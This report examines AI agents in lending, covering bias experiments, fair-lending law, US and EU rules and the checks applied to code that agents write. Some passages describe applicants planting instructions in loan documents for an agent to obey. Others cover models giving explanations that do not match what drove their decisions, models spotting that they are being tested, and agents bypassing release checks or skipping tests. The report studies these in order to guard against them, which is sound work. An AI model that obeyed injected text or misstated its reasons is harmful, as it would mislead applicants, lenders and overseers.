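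An agent adds little to the pricing of Leila's loan, because software can work out the rate from her score and the size of her deposit. It could do more in corporate lending, where the two sides negotiate the terms. The agent could also recommend whether to lend, or make that decision subject to an underwriter's approval. If the lender refuses Leila, it must send her an adverse action notice stating its reasons.

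Lenders already use statistical models during the loan to flag borrowers who may miss payments. An agent could contact Leila, offer her several repayment plans and set up the one she picks. For a corporate loan, it could watch the borrower's accounts for signs of trouble. The Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) warns that each alert is also dated evidence of when the bank could have known about a problem. Managers may begin to ignore the alerts if there are too many.

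### What lenders have deployed

It is hard to find out how much of this lenders already do. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys by the Bank of England and McKinsey which found that 75–80% of firms use AI, but such figures don't separate an agent that assesses borrowers from a chatbot. In June 2026, CNA reported that banks had extended AI to credit underwriting and, citing unnamed sources, that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had begun asking banks to map how they use AI in lending. If the regulators were still collecting this information, outsiders can hardly know how many loan decisions involve an agent.

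There is better evidence that lenders use AI to handle documents and draft memos. The questions in MortarBench came from a chatbot that mortgage staff were already using. In corporate lending, a legal commentary in The Legal 500 describes tools that extract figures from accounts, flag possible breaches of loan conditions and help to write credit memos, but it gives no adoption figures. In American Banker's *Goldman Sachs, Capital One prep for self-driving AI agents*, the head of Auquan, which sells to private lenders, says its agent drafts a screening memo that would take an analyst two to three days. She claims its accuracy is "90% plus".

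The evidence on decisions points to more caution. Goldman Sachs's chief information officer told American Banker in early 2025 that the bank's AI "never acts by itself", and that agents would not work independently until their error rates were close to zero. Quick and colleagues describe underwriting systems in which predictive models can make the main assessment and staff can make the final decision, although the division of work varies.

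A drafting tool can also gain authority without anyone deciding that it should, as HMRC's data match did. The Legal 500 describes a hypothetical bank that buys a tool to extract figures from accounts. The tool later begins to flag risks and draft parts of the memo, and eventually the bank's risk ratings follow its output, but nobody has updated the credit policy.

An error in a drafted memo can do harm even if a committee makes the decision, because the committee relies on the memo's figures. For *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four AI systems write 1,440 memos about public companies, then compared 77,272 claims in the memos with the companies' official documents. Fewer than 2% of the claims contradicted the documents, but 37–41% of the memos contained at least one such claim. These memos were for stock investors, but a credit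 memo uses many of the same figures.

The errors were also concentrated in a minority of memos. Codex, OpenAI's agent, made about 63 claims per memo, of which 1.8% were wrong. If the errors had been independent, about two-thirds of its memos would have contained at least one. Only 37% did, and those had three errors on average. Codex also stated 132 times that a company had not disclosed a figure when it had. A lender that believed such a statement might turn down a sound borrower or ask for information it already had.

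Invented figures are less common but harder to spot. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of realistic financial tasks, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were good at extracting information but occasionally put fabricated values among correct ones. They also often replaced formulas with fixed numbers, so a reviewer couldn't trace how the models reached a total.

### Experiments with race and approval

Bowen and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on language models as underwriters, in a paper whose first version dates from May 2024. They made 6,000 versions of 1,000 real US mortgage applications by giving each one of three credit scores and labelling the applicant as Black or white. GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones, and recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. The approval gap grew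 to 13.3 points for applicants with low credit scores. Eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI showed similar patterns.

The researchers then told GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias". The approval gap disappeared, and the gap in interest rates fell to 0.14 points. The remedy was easy to apply, but its effect shows how much the outcome depended on a few words in the prompt.

Real lenders don't normally give a model the applicant's race. In slides from January, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) report an approval gap of 1.3 points when only the applicant's name suggested race. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, finds that observable risk explains most of the racial gap in real lenders' refusals. The remaining gap is one to two points, at least partly because of risk factors missing from the data.

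Newer experiments that vary people's names find no clear racial gap. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, more than 40,000 requests about job applicants, borrowers and patients. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a significant difference after statistical correction. The study used only 12 loan profiles and could not rule out a small penalty when a model ranks several borrowers side by side.

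The models may also have shown less bias because the task was recognisable as a test. When the applications were identical except for the names, the models described the task as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. When the researchers varied the applications to disguise the comparison, that figure was 2%, and the researchers still found no clear gap.

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) gives a reason to keep testing anyway. The two researchers, who work at the Bank of England but do not write on its behalf, gave Gemma 3, a mid-sized open model, 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved both groups equally often. The researchers then measured how its internal activity differed between the two groups and added a multiple of that difference to its activity while it processed other applications, which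 in some cases reversed nearly all its decisions. No applicant could do this, and it isn't evidence that the model discriminates in normal use. But the researchers also found that changing the prompt or retraining the model slightly could make the bias affect its decisions, and a lender might make such changes for other reasons.

These experiments mostly give the model a tidy summary of the applicant, while an agent would first have to extract the facts from documents. Bias can enter at that step. Toles and colleagues added payments from people with different names to bank statements and asked seven models which deposits might come from abroad. The models picked out 16% of the payments from people with English names and 74% of those from people with non-English names. Non-Latin scripts caused much of the difference, but a US bank statement would usually spell Leila's father's name in Latin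 letters. With Arabic names spelled that way, Gemini and GPT-5.5 flagged none of them, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged all of them.

If an agent wrongly marked the gift from Leila's father as foreign, the lender might ask her for extra paperwork or delay the loan. A test that changed only the name on her application would miss this mistake. Bank statements can also reveal her religion through donations, or a disability through benefit payments, even if her name is removed. A test of approvals alone may miss other effects. In the simulated credit decisions of *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026), signs of a prestigious education changed applicants' scores even where approvals barely differed.

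### Wording and hidden instructions

The lender's wording of the prompt can also change the result. In *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models*, Yang (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to predict which borrowers would default on 10,000 online loans. Given the same information, it predicted that 1.7% would default when told to act as the borrower and 36.1% when told to act as a credit expert. The true figure was about 12%. Azime and colleagues found that accuracy and fairness also depended on whether the same facts came as a list, a table or a sentence.

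GPT-3.5 is very old, and recent models may give steadier results. Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their hiring instructions in two ways and found no effect on racial gaps. They did not test whether rewording changes a lender's overall approval rate, and a lender would need to know that before editing a prompt.

Applicants may also try to influence the agent through prompt injection, which means putting text into material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Loan files are vulnerable because applicants supply many of the documents and have a strong interest in the outcome. Third parties also write some of the text, such as payment references. An agent might obey an injected instruction, whereas a human underwriter who found a sentence addressed to a computer would suspect fraud.

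The damage a deceptive application could do depends on the agent's powers. An agent that only extracts figures could report a false income, while one that can release money could pay out a loan. A lender can limit the risk by keeping the credit score, the policy limits and the final approval in software that never reads the applicant's text. It can also get income data directly from the employer or bank, since the scoring software would otherwise accept a false income passed on by the agent.

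### What the lender never finds out

Even an honest and careful lender would struggle to tell whether its agent decides well, because it sees repayments only from people who got a loan. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Suppose a lender's underwriters approved 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 30 of the 600 defaulted. The lender then runs an agent on the same files, and the agent also approves 600 applicants, including some the underwriters rejected.

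| | Applicants | Defaults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both approve | 500 | 15 |
| Underwriters approve, agent refuses | 100 | 15 |
| Underwriters refuse, agent approves | 100 | Unknown |
| Both refuse | 300 | Unknown |

The agent would have avoided half the defaults by refusing only 100 of the borrowers, but it would have lent to 100 other people in their place. Those people never got a loan, so the lender's records don't show how many would have defaulted. If five had, the agent's total would be 20 defaults, a third fewer than the underwriters'. If 30 had, its total would be 45, or 50% more. The records also don't show how many of the 300 people that both the agent and the underwriters refused would have repaid.

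The lender could estimate whether rejected applicants would have repaid by looking at approved applicants who seem similar on paper. However, its underwriters may have rejected people for reasons they didn't record, such as evasive answers on the phone. It would be more reliable to lend to a random sample of applicants the lender would otherwise refuse. If it made 100 loans of $10,000 each and 30 borrowers defaulted, it could lose up to $300,000, and those 30 people would be left with debts they couldn't pay.

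Researchers also lack data on refused applicants. Bowen and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo's suggested interest rates predicted which borrowers would fall behind, but added no statistically significant information once the credit score was included. Real lenders had approved every loan in that test, so it did not cover refused applicants. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) audited an online lender's prices but could not assess its approvals. A lender that refused some minority applicants at random and offered fair rates to the rest would pass such an audit.

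The results also arrive late. The loans in Yang's data ran for 36 months. A lender that starts using an agent now won't have complete results for its first three-year loans until 2029, and by then it will probably have replaced the model several times.

### Cost, speed, consistency and access

The first argument for using agents is cost. Yang paid $140 for GPT-3.5 to assess 10,000 loans, or 1.4 cents each. An agent that reads a whole mortgage file would cost far more, and if an underwriter who earns $40 an hour spends half an hour checking its work, that adds $20. The savings therefore depend largely on how much checking the lender is willing to give up. The time saved also depends on this, because someone still has to verify the figures in a memo that an agent drafts in minutes.

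Supporters also expect agents to be more consistent than people. Toles and colleagues tested Gemini's consistency by asking it each question about two different sets of documents. The model was fairly consistent, including in its mistakes. When it answered a question wrong for the first set, it also got it wrong for the second 76% of the time, compared with 7% when its first answer was right.

The most attractive claim is that agents could help people with thin credit files, who have borrowed too little for a credit score to be informative. An agent could look for other evidence, such as years of rent paid on time. Cheaper checks would matter most for small loans. A $20 check costs 4% of a $500 loan but less than 0.01% of Leila's mortgage. Some of the people Quick and colleagues interviewed believe agents could make very small loans worthwhile for lenders, but this is an expectation, not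 a test result.

But lenders have few repayment records for people with thin files, so they can't easily check whether the agent judges them well. Some of these people also use financial services that models handle unevenly. Toles and colleagues added payments through informal networks such as hawala, which many low-income migrants use to send money home, and asked models questions unrelated to foreign payments. Gemini included these payments in its answers 23 percentage points more often than payments through foreign payment apps, while Claude included them seven points less often. To reach such borrowers, a lender would have to offer small loans to some whom its old process would have refused and record how many repaid.

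## Explaining refusals, testing for discrimination and supervising lenders

If a lender refuses Leila a mortgage, US law gives her a right to know why. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex, religion, age or marital status. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the lender to send her an adverse action notice within 30 days of receiving her completed application. The notice must include either the main reasons for the refusal or a statement that she can ask for them.

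The reasons have to be specific, so a lender can't just write that Leila's score was too low or that she didn't meet its internal standards. The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. All of this applies whether a person or a machine made the decision.

The rules are written for a decision-maker who knows what she considered. Regulation B classes any lending method that isn't a statistically sound scoring system as "judgmental", which would probably include an agent that reads a file and reaches its own conclusion. Under the commentary, the reasons given for a judgmental refusal must be based on what the person making the decision actually reviewed. To meet that standard, an agent would have to state which facts counted against Leila, show where in her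 file it found them, and give some evidence that they led to the refusal.

A notice can meet the standard and still leave a mistake hidden. Suppose the agent treats Leila's monthly $450 payment to a friend as a debt, which takes her over the lender's 43% limit. The payment could be her share of a childminder's wages, but the lender's letter might give the reason as debts that are too high for her income. That reason is specific, and it is the agent's real reason. Regulation B doesn't require the lender to explain how a factor counted against her, so she may never learn which payment caused the problem. If the letter named the payment, she could correct the error with a phone call.

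### Reasons computed from a score and reasons written by a model

Lenders that use a scoring model can calculate their reasons for refusing a loan. Suppose Tom applies for a car loan and scores 103 when the pass mark is 128. One method the commentary accepts is to compare his points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed.

| Factor | Tom's points | Average for applicants who just passed | Shortfall |
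| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| Card balances relative to limits | 25 | 35 | 10 |
| Time in current job | 33 | 35 | 2 |
| Savings | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 103 | 130 | 27 |

Tom's notice would give his short credit history and high card balances as the main reasons. More complicated models don't have a simple list of points, but a lender can still estimate how much each fact moved Tom's score away from a typical applicant's. Different estimation methods can rank the facts differently, so the reasons can be disputed. But they come from the same calculation as the decision, and an auditor can repeat that calculation.

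By contrast, when a language model refuses Tom a loan and then explains why, it generates the explanation as more text. Nothing in how the model works guarantees that this text describes what led to the refusal. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what led to the decision.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models tended to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested newer models that write out their reasoning before they answer, by slipping hints into the questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

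Those models are now old, and the experiments used quiz questions instead of loan files, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a current agent would misstate its reasons to Tom. A lender would have to test its own agent to find that out. But the experiments show that how convincing an explanation sounds is weak evidence of its accuracy.

One way is to change the fact the agent cites and run the file again. Suppose the agent refuses Leila in 18 of 20 runs and cites the $450 payment. If it refuses her in only three of 20 runs without the payment, the payment clearly mattered. If it still refuses her in 17, either the stated reason had little to do with the decision or some other problem was enough for a refusal. The lender could find out which by also removing the other problems, one at a time and then together. This could take well over 40 runs for one applicant, so a lender might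 do it only for a sample of refusals. The sample would show how often the agent's reasons are wrong, but it would not show whether Leila's are wrong unless her file was included.

Keeping the agent out of refusals is safer. The agent could extract the figures, and ordinary software could compare them with the limits and record the reason for any refusal. The lender would then lose the flexibility that made an agent attractive, such as the ability to accept a gap in income that a hospital's letter explains. As a compromise, the lender could let the agent propose exceptions in an applicant's favour but allow only the rules or a human underwriter to refuse. Every refusal would then have a traceable reason. The lender would still need to check who gets the exceptions, because an agent that makes them mainly for one group discriminates against everyone else.

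### What an approval ratio can prove

A lender's stated reason for refusing a loan can be true and still discriminatory. Nobody can tell this from a single refusal letter, so testers compare approval rates between groups. If a lender approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another, the ratio of the two rates is 0.75. US employment regulators have treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign since 1978, and many people who test lending models have adopted that threshold, although no lending law makes it a limit.

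A gap of 15 percentage points is almost certainly not due to chance if each group has 1,000 applicants, but with 20 in each group the same percentages mean 12 approvals against nine, which could easily be luck. The ratio also depends on whether the tester counts approvals or refusals. If a lender approves 95% of one group and 80% of the other, the ratio of approval rates is 0.84 and the lender passes, although it refuses the second group four times as often.

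Even a gap that isn't due to chance may have an innocent explanation. In the table below, the lender approves 70% of applicants with low debts and 20% of those with high debts, whichever group they belong to.

| | First group | Second group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low debts: approved / applied | 560 / 800 | 350 / 500 |
| High debts: approved / applied | 40 / 200 | 100 / 500 |
| All: approved / applied | 600 / 1,000 | 450 / 1,000 |

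The whole gap comes from the larger number of people with high debts in the second group. This rules out the simplest kind of discrimination, in which the lender treats people with the same debts differently. It doesn't show whether the lender needs such a strict debt rule, or whether the agent measured debts equally accurately in both groups. If the agent mistook family support for loan repayments more often in the second group, some of those 500 people don't have high debts, and a tester who relies on the agent's figures will miss the error.

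Testers also need to know which group each applicant belongs to. US mortgage lenders collect data on race, but Regulation B generally forbids other lenders from asking about it. For other loans, testers have to estimate race from surnames and addresses, which makes comparisons between groups less accurate.

After finding a gap, a lender can look for a less discriminatory model, one that predicts repayment about as well but produces a smaller gap. With a scoring model, it can train hundreds of versions with different variables and compare them. Suppose the current model ranks a good borrower above a bad one 73% of the time and has an approval ratio of 0.75, while another version manages 72.8% with a ratio of 0.86. The lender would struggle to justify keeping the current model. It would have a better argument if the other version managed only 68%, because switching would leave more borrowers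 with loans they couldn't repay.

An agent gives the lender more to vary, including its instructions, its tools and the underlying model. In Bowen and colleagues' experiment, three words in the prompt removed the approval gap, which suggests that the search can be worthwhile. But it costs more, because testing 20 versions of the prompt on 1,000 files takes 20,000 runs. One version may also look best only by chance, so the lender should test it again on files that weren't used in the search.

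The agent's inconsistency also makes discrimination harder to test for. If it approves a borderline file half the time, it will give two identical files different outcomes half the time. A single pair of applicants who differ only in name therefore can't show whether the agent discriminates, and the tester has to run each version many times. Updates are also hard to check on live cases. If a small lender had 200 applicants from each group in a month and measured a 15-point gap in approval rates, it could only say that the true gap was probably between five and 25 points. It might take months to notice that a new model had widened the gap.

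Approval ratios can also leave out applicants who give up. If an agent repeatedly asks applicants from one group for more documents, as it might after wrongly marking a gift as foreign, some will withdraw, and the lender won't record a refusal. The test should therefore include everyone who applied, and also compare how long each group's applicants waited and how many documents they had to send.

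### US law on unequal outcomes

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Ratios like the one above are mainly evidence of disparate impact.

Until this year, Regulation B covered both. Its "effects test" for disparate impact dated from 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center's critique, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026). In April 2025, an executive order told federal agencies to remove disparate impact from their rules and enforcement. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, proposed to do so that November and received more than 64,000 comments, according to Consumer Finance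 Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). The final rule came out largely unchanged on 22 April 2026 and took effect on 21 July. Under the new rule, ECOA doesn't allow disparate impact claims.

The dispute is about what Congress meant when it passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974. According to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* (2026), the CFPB points out that the Supreme Court has not recognised disparate-impact claims under every anti-discrimination law. Consumer Finance Monitor considers the old approach well-intentioned but often beyond the clear language of the act. NCLC replies that Congress, the courts and regulators had consistently taken the opposite view for 50 years. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*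 (2026) warns that courts may not accept the CFPB's reading. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, judges have not had to defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear law, so the rule may not protect a lender that an applicant sues.

The rule matters less for the CFPB's own enforcement than its wording suggests. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact and was concentrating on direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Such evidence is hard to find when an agent makes the decision. A model that marks down certain neighbourhoods leaves no sign of a motive, such as the revealing email a prejudiced underwriter might write.

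Tests that change only an applicant's name still matter under the new rule. If an agent refuses Black applicants whom it would approve if they had white-sounding names, that is disparate treatment, which Regulation B's commentary has long stated is illegal even without a conscious intent to discriminate. A lender that abandons all fair lending tests because of the CFPB's rule would take a considerable risk.

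Other laws still cover disparate impact. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that people can bring such claims under the Fair Housing Act, which applies to home loans, and an agency can't overturn that decision with a rule. The Court also required claimants to identify the policy that caused the disparity, as a statistical gap alone isn't enough. This may be difficult with an agent, because the cause could be a sentence in the prompt, a tendency of the underlying model or the way the agent sorts bank payments, and the claimant can't see any of them. Leila could at least try to bring such a claim over her mortgage. Tom, who wants a car loan, would have to persuade a court that the CFPB is wrong or rely on state law.

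States have begun to act. In July 2025, the attorney general of Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. She alleged that Earnest's underwriting model had used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that the company had failed to test its models for such effects. The variable probably helped to predict repayment, but using it meant counting other students' records against the applicant, much as Svea Ekonomi had counted other Finnish speakers' records against the man it refused.

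### The European rules

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender can automate the decision if it needs to do so for a contract, if a law allows it or if the applicant explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the applicant give her point of view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

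A lender might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on each decision. The EU Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same logic, an agent that only recommends refusals could count as the decision-maker if underwriters almost always follow it. The law would then treat the second degree of delegation, on the scale at the start of this report, as the fifth.

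A second judgment, from February 2025, deals with explanations. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a contract worth about ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles applied to her data. A formula would not be enough, but Dun & Bradstreet might instead tell her how different data would have changed the result. If it claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to show them to a court or data protection authority, which weighs its interest in secrecy against her interest in an explanation.

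A lender that uses an agent could follow the Court's suggestion by running the rerun test described above. It could tell Leila that the agent would have approved her without the $450 payment, but only after checking that this is true. A general description of how language models work wouldn't help her, and neither would an explanation the model wrote after the decision if nobody knows whether it reflects the actual reasons for the decision.

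The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone is refused. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, check data quality, keep logs, document the systems and design them for human oversight. Many lenders will also have to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. The category covers loans to individuals, so an agent that assesses a company for a corporate loan would normally fall outside it. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

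Some credit agents may fall outside the category, because the act exempts systems that do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The exemption could cover a tool that sorts documents into folders, but it never applies to a system that profiles people. An agent that reads Leila's bank statements to judge her finances is almost certainly profiling her. Until December 2027, the GDPR remains her main protection against a bad automated decision.

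### How US bank supervisors would treat an agent

Bank supervisors can also detect problems by examining a lender before any applicant complains. In the United States, they have long expected banks to practise model risk management, which means keeping a list of the models they rely on, validating them and monitoring how they perform. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced the main guidance, which dated from 2011.

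The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) calls "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes software that follows fixed rules with no basis in statistical theory. In Leila's case, the guidance would apply to the model that estimates her risk of default but not to the agent that decides whether her payments are debts. Supervisors so have more detailed guidance for the part of the process that banks already understand best. The guidance isn't binding, and the OCC promises not to criticise a bank for departing from it.

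The OCC returned to the subject on 4 November 2026 with a bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026), and a framework for its examiners. The Trump administration now calls artificial intelligence in general "super intelligence", and the term does not mean that the systems are cleverer than people. The framework has sixteen components, such as data governance, testing and vendor risk, which the OCC groups under six pillars: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance.

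The main principle of the OCC's supervisory framework (2026) is that controls should depend on the possible consequences of a failure, not on how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. Examiners can look at seven factors: the consequences of the decision, whether the bank can reverse it, the impact on customers or finances, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability and provenance (Steptoe, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking*, 2026). Explainability includes whether a bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for an adverse action notice (The Legal 500, *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk*, 2026).

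The framework sorts uses of AI into four tiers, from critical (Tier 1) to low risk (Tier 4). Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) reproduces the OCC's examples, which indicate roughly where three lending agents would fall.

| What the agent does | Closest OCC example | Probable tier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summarises a company's accounts for a credit memo that an analyst writes | Document summaries for credit memos | 3 (moderate) |
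| Drafts the whole memo and recommends whether to lend | AI-assisted underwriting | 2 (high) |
| Grants or refuses consumer credit within seconds | Real-time credit decisions | 1 (critical) |

The first agent belongs in Tier 3 only if a person must review its work, the data is not very sensitive and the bank can undo any mistake. It might not qualify if it writes memos from a family's payslips and bank statements. The second agent belongs in Tier 2 because the OCC's profile for that tier includes tools that carry great weight in a decision, even if a committee makes it. The third stays in Tier 1 even if an employee watches its decisions on a screen, because the borrower may already have the money by the time she notices an error.

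The hypothetical bank's extraction tool would have moved from Tier 3 to Tier 2 as it gradually came to drive the bank's risk ratings. The OCC anticipates this kind of drift. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) reports that examiners may treat activity outside an agent's approved purpose as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. A bank that wrote down the tool's purpose in advance could compare its current use with that record.

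The tiers don't determine what a bank has to do. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that they have no compulsory scoring formula or fixed set of controls. The framework creates no new duties, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) points out that examiners may still refer to it. A bank with a Tier 1 agent should therefore expect more questions than one whose staff use a chatbot to edit emails.

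### Flexible supervision or a gap

The OCC argues for flexibility because both the technology and the banks vary too much for fixed rules. It calls the framework a living document and plans to update it regularly. A rule requiring one validation a year, for example, would suit a scoring model that stays the same all year, but not an agent whose supplier changes the model every few months. National Law Review (2026) explains that the OCC recognises this problem and encourages tests that take account of changing behaviour. Detailed rules would also cost a small bank proportionately more than a large one. Meanwhile, banks already have a duty to give true reasons for refusals and not to discriminate.

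American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) criticized the April guidance for leaving bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves. The November framework, which came later, partly addresses this complaint by giving examiners a list of things to ask about. But Mayer Brown observes that the framework's language is largely permissive, describing what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. The framework doesn't instruct banks to test their agents' reasons.

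Examiners also have less power to demand changes. According to Crowell & Moring, since 2 November 2026 the OCC can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal demand that a bank fix something, only if the bank has broken a banking-related law or its imprudent practices meet the criteria for material financial risk. Suppose a bank's agent marks down car loan applicants who receive money through hawala, and so refuses many reliable borrowers from migrant families. The bank loses the profit on perhaps 200 loans, a trivial loss for a large bank. If the CFPB's reading of ECOA holds, the pattern may not break federal law. An examiner could raise the problem with the bank, but might have no grounds for a formal demand.

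The OCC has relaxed other checks at banks with less than $30 billion in assets. Since January 2026, it has no longer required a fair lending risk assessment in every examination cycle, according to Moore & Van Allen's *OCC Bulletins And Proposed Rules Provide Relief For Community Banks* (2025). Examiners can still do one if a bank's risks justify it. ABA Banking Journal's *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks* (2025) reports that the OCC will also not criticise these banks solely for how often or how thoroughly they validate their models. Each change is understandable, because most small banks have simple models and few staff. But together they make it less likely that anyone outside a bank would notice if its agent was discriminating.

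The case for flexibility is strong when errors mainly cost the bank money, because the bank then has its own reasons to find them. It is weaker for wrongful refusals, which mostly harm the applicant. A few binding duties could cover these refusals without prescribing any technology. Before letting an agent refuse anyone, a lender could be required to show that the agent's stated reasons hold up in a rerun test and that approval rates don't differ between groups for reasons the lender can't justify. The lender would then have to repeat both tests after every update.

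Such duties would also have to reach lenders that the OCC doesn't supervise. Nonbank companies make many US mortgages and consumer loans, mostly under state supervision. State bank supervisors published an AI framework for examiners in September 2026. Steptoe describes it, like the OCC's, as an approach to assessing risk within existing rules.

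## How code written by agents is checked before release

A mistake in a lender's software can affect every borrower on the same day, rather than one applicant at a time as an underwriter's mistake does. Developers therefore put each change through a series of checks before customers get it. Most of these checks date from when people wrote all the code.

Suppose a lender charges borrowers $40 when they pay late. It asks its software supplier to change the software to waive the fee for anyone who pays up to ten days late, and the supplier gives the job to an agent.

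### One change from request to release

The lender's request is the specification, the statement of what the code should do. It doesn't specify whether the ten days run until the borrower sends the money or until the lender's bank credits it, which may be several days later. A developer who knows the business might ask, and so might an agent. But the agent might instead choose the bank's date without asking, and every later check would then compare the code with that choice.

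The agent works on a branch, a separate copy of the code, and saves its changes in bundles called commits. It adds two tests, which check that a payment nine days late costs the borrower nothing and that one 11 days late costs $40. Software runs these tests and the older regression tests, which check that the rest of the payment system still works. A security scanner then searches the code for known weaknesses. The agent opens a pull request, a colleague reviews the changed lines, and once she approves them, someone merges them into the main code. The change reaches borrowers after the supplier packages the code into a release and the lender installs it.

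| Step | What it can establish | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | What the lender asked for | Whether the lender asked for the right thing |
| Automated tests | That the tested payments get the expected fee | Any payment that nobody tested |
| Security scan | That the code has none of the weaknesses the scanner looks for | A feature that is unsafe by design, such as a page where borrowers can edit their own payment dates |
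| Review | That a colleague who knows the purpose found no fault | Faults that she overlooked or had no time to look for |
| Merge | That the change fits the latest version of the code | How the change behaves with real borrowers |

The checks catch more mistakes when different people or systems carry them out. If the agent misreads "ten days" as ten working days, it will probably write tests with the same mistake, and its code will pass them. An agent with direct access to the running system can also bypass these checks and do damage.

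### How much code agents write

Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and Google says AI wrote 75% of its new code. Both companies sell coding agents, and nobody outside them has verified the figures. The figures aren't directly comparable because one covers merged code and the other covers new code, and neither measures how closely people checked the work.

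Independent counts are lower. *Agentic Much?* (2026) looked for traces of coding agents in 128,018 projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and estimated that 22–29% had adopted them by February. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations with AI projects and found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by the end of its study period. Both figures are probably too low because some AI use leaves no trace. By contrast, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a mid-sized software company that labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored by April.

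*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer used AI agents to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into another, Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig and suffered from crashes and memory leaks. Rust automatically rules out many such errors. Sumner estimated that three engineers would need about a year to translate the program by hand. In May 2026, the agents did it in 11 days, for about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices.

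He began with a three-hour discussion with Claude that produced a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. He then ran a trial on three of the 1,448 files. After that, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a file, and at least two others reviewed the result. The reviewers saw only the changed code, without the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case they noticed that the program would release the same memory twice. The code looked plausible and had been accepted by Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a working application.

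Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading outputs and looking for problems. When he found one, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code himself. Early on, for example, some agents ran commands that interfered with the others' unsaved work, so he banned those commands. He merged more than a million new lines on 14 May, after all of Bun's tests had passed on six platforms and he had confirmed that the agents hadn't skipped any tests.

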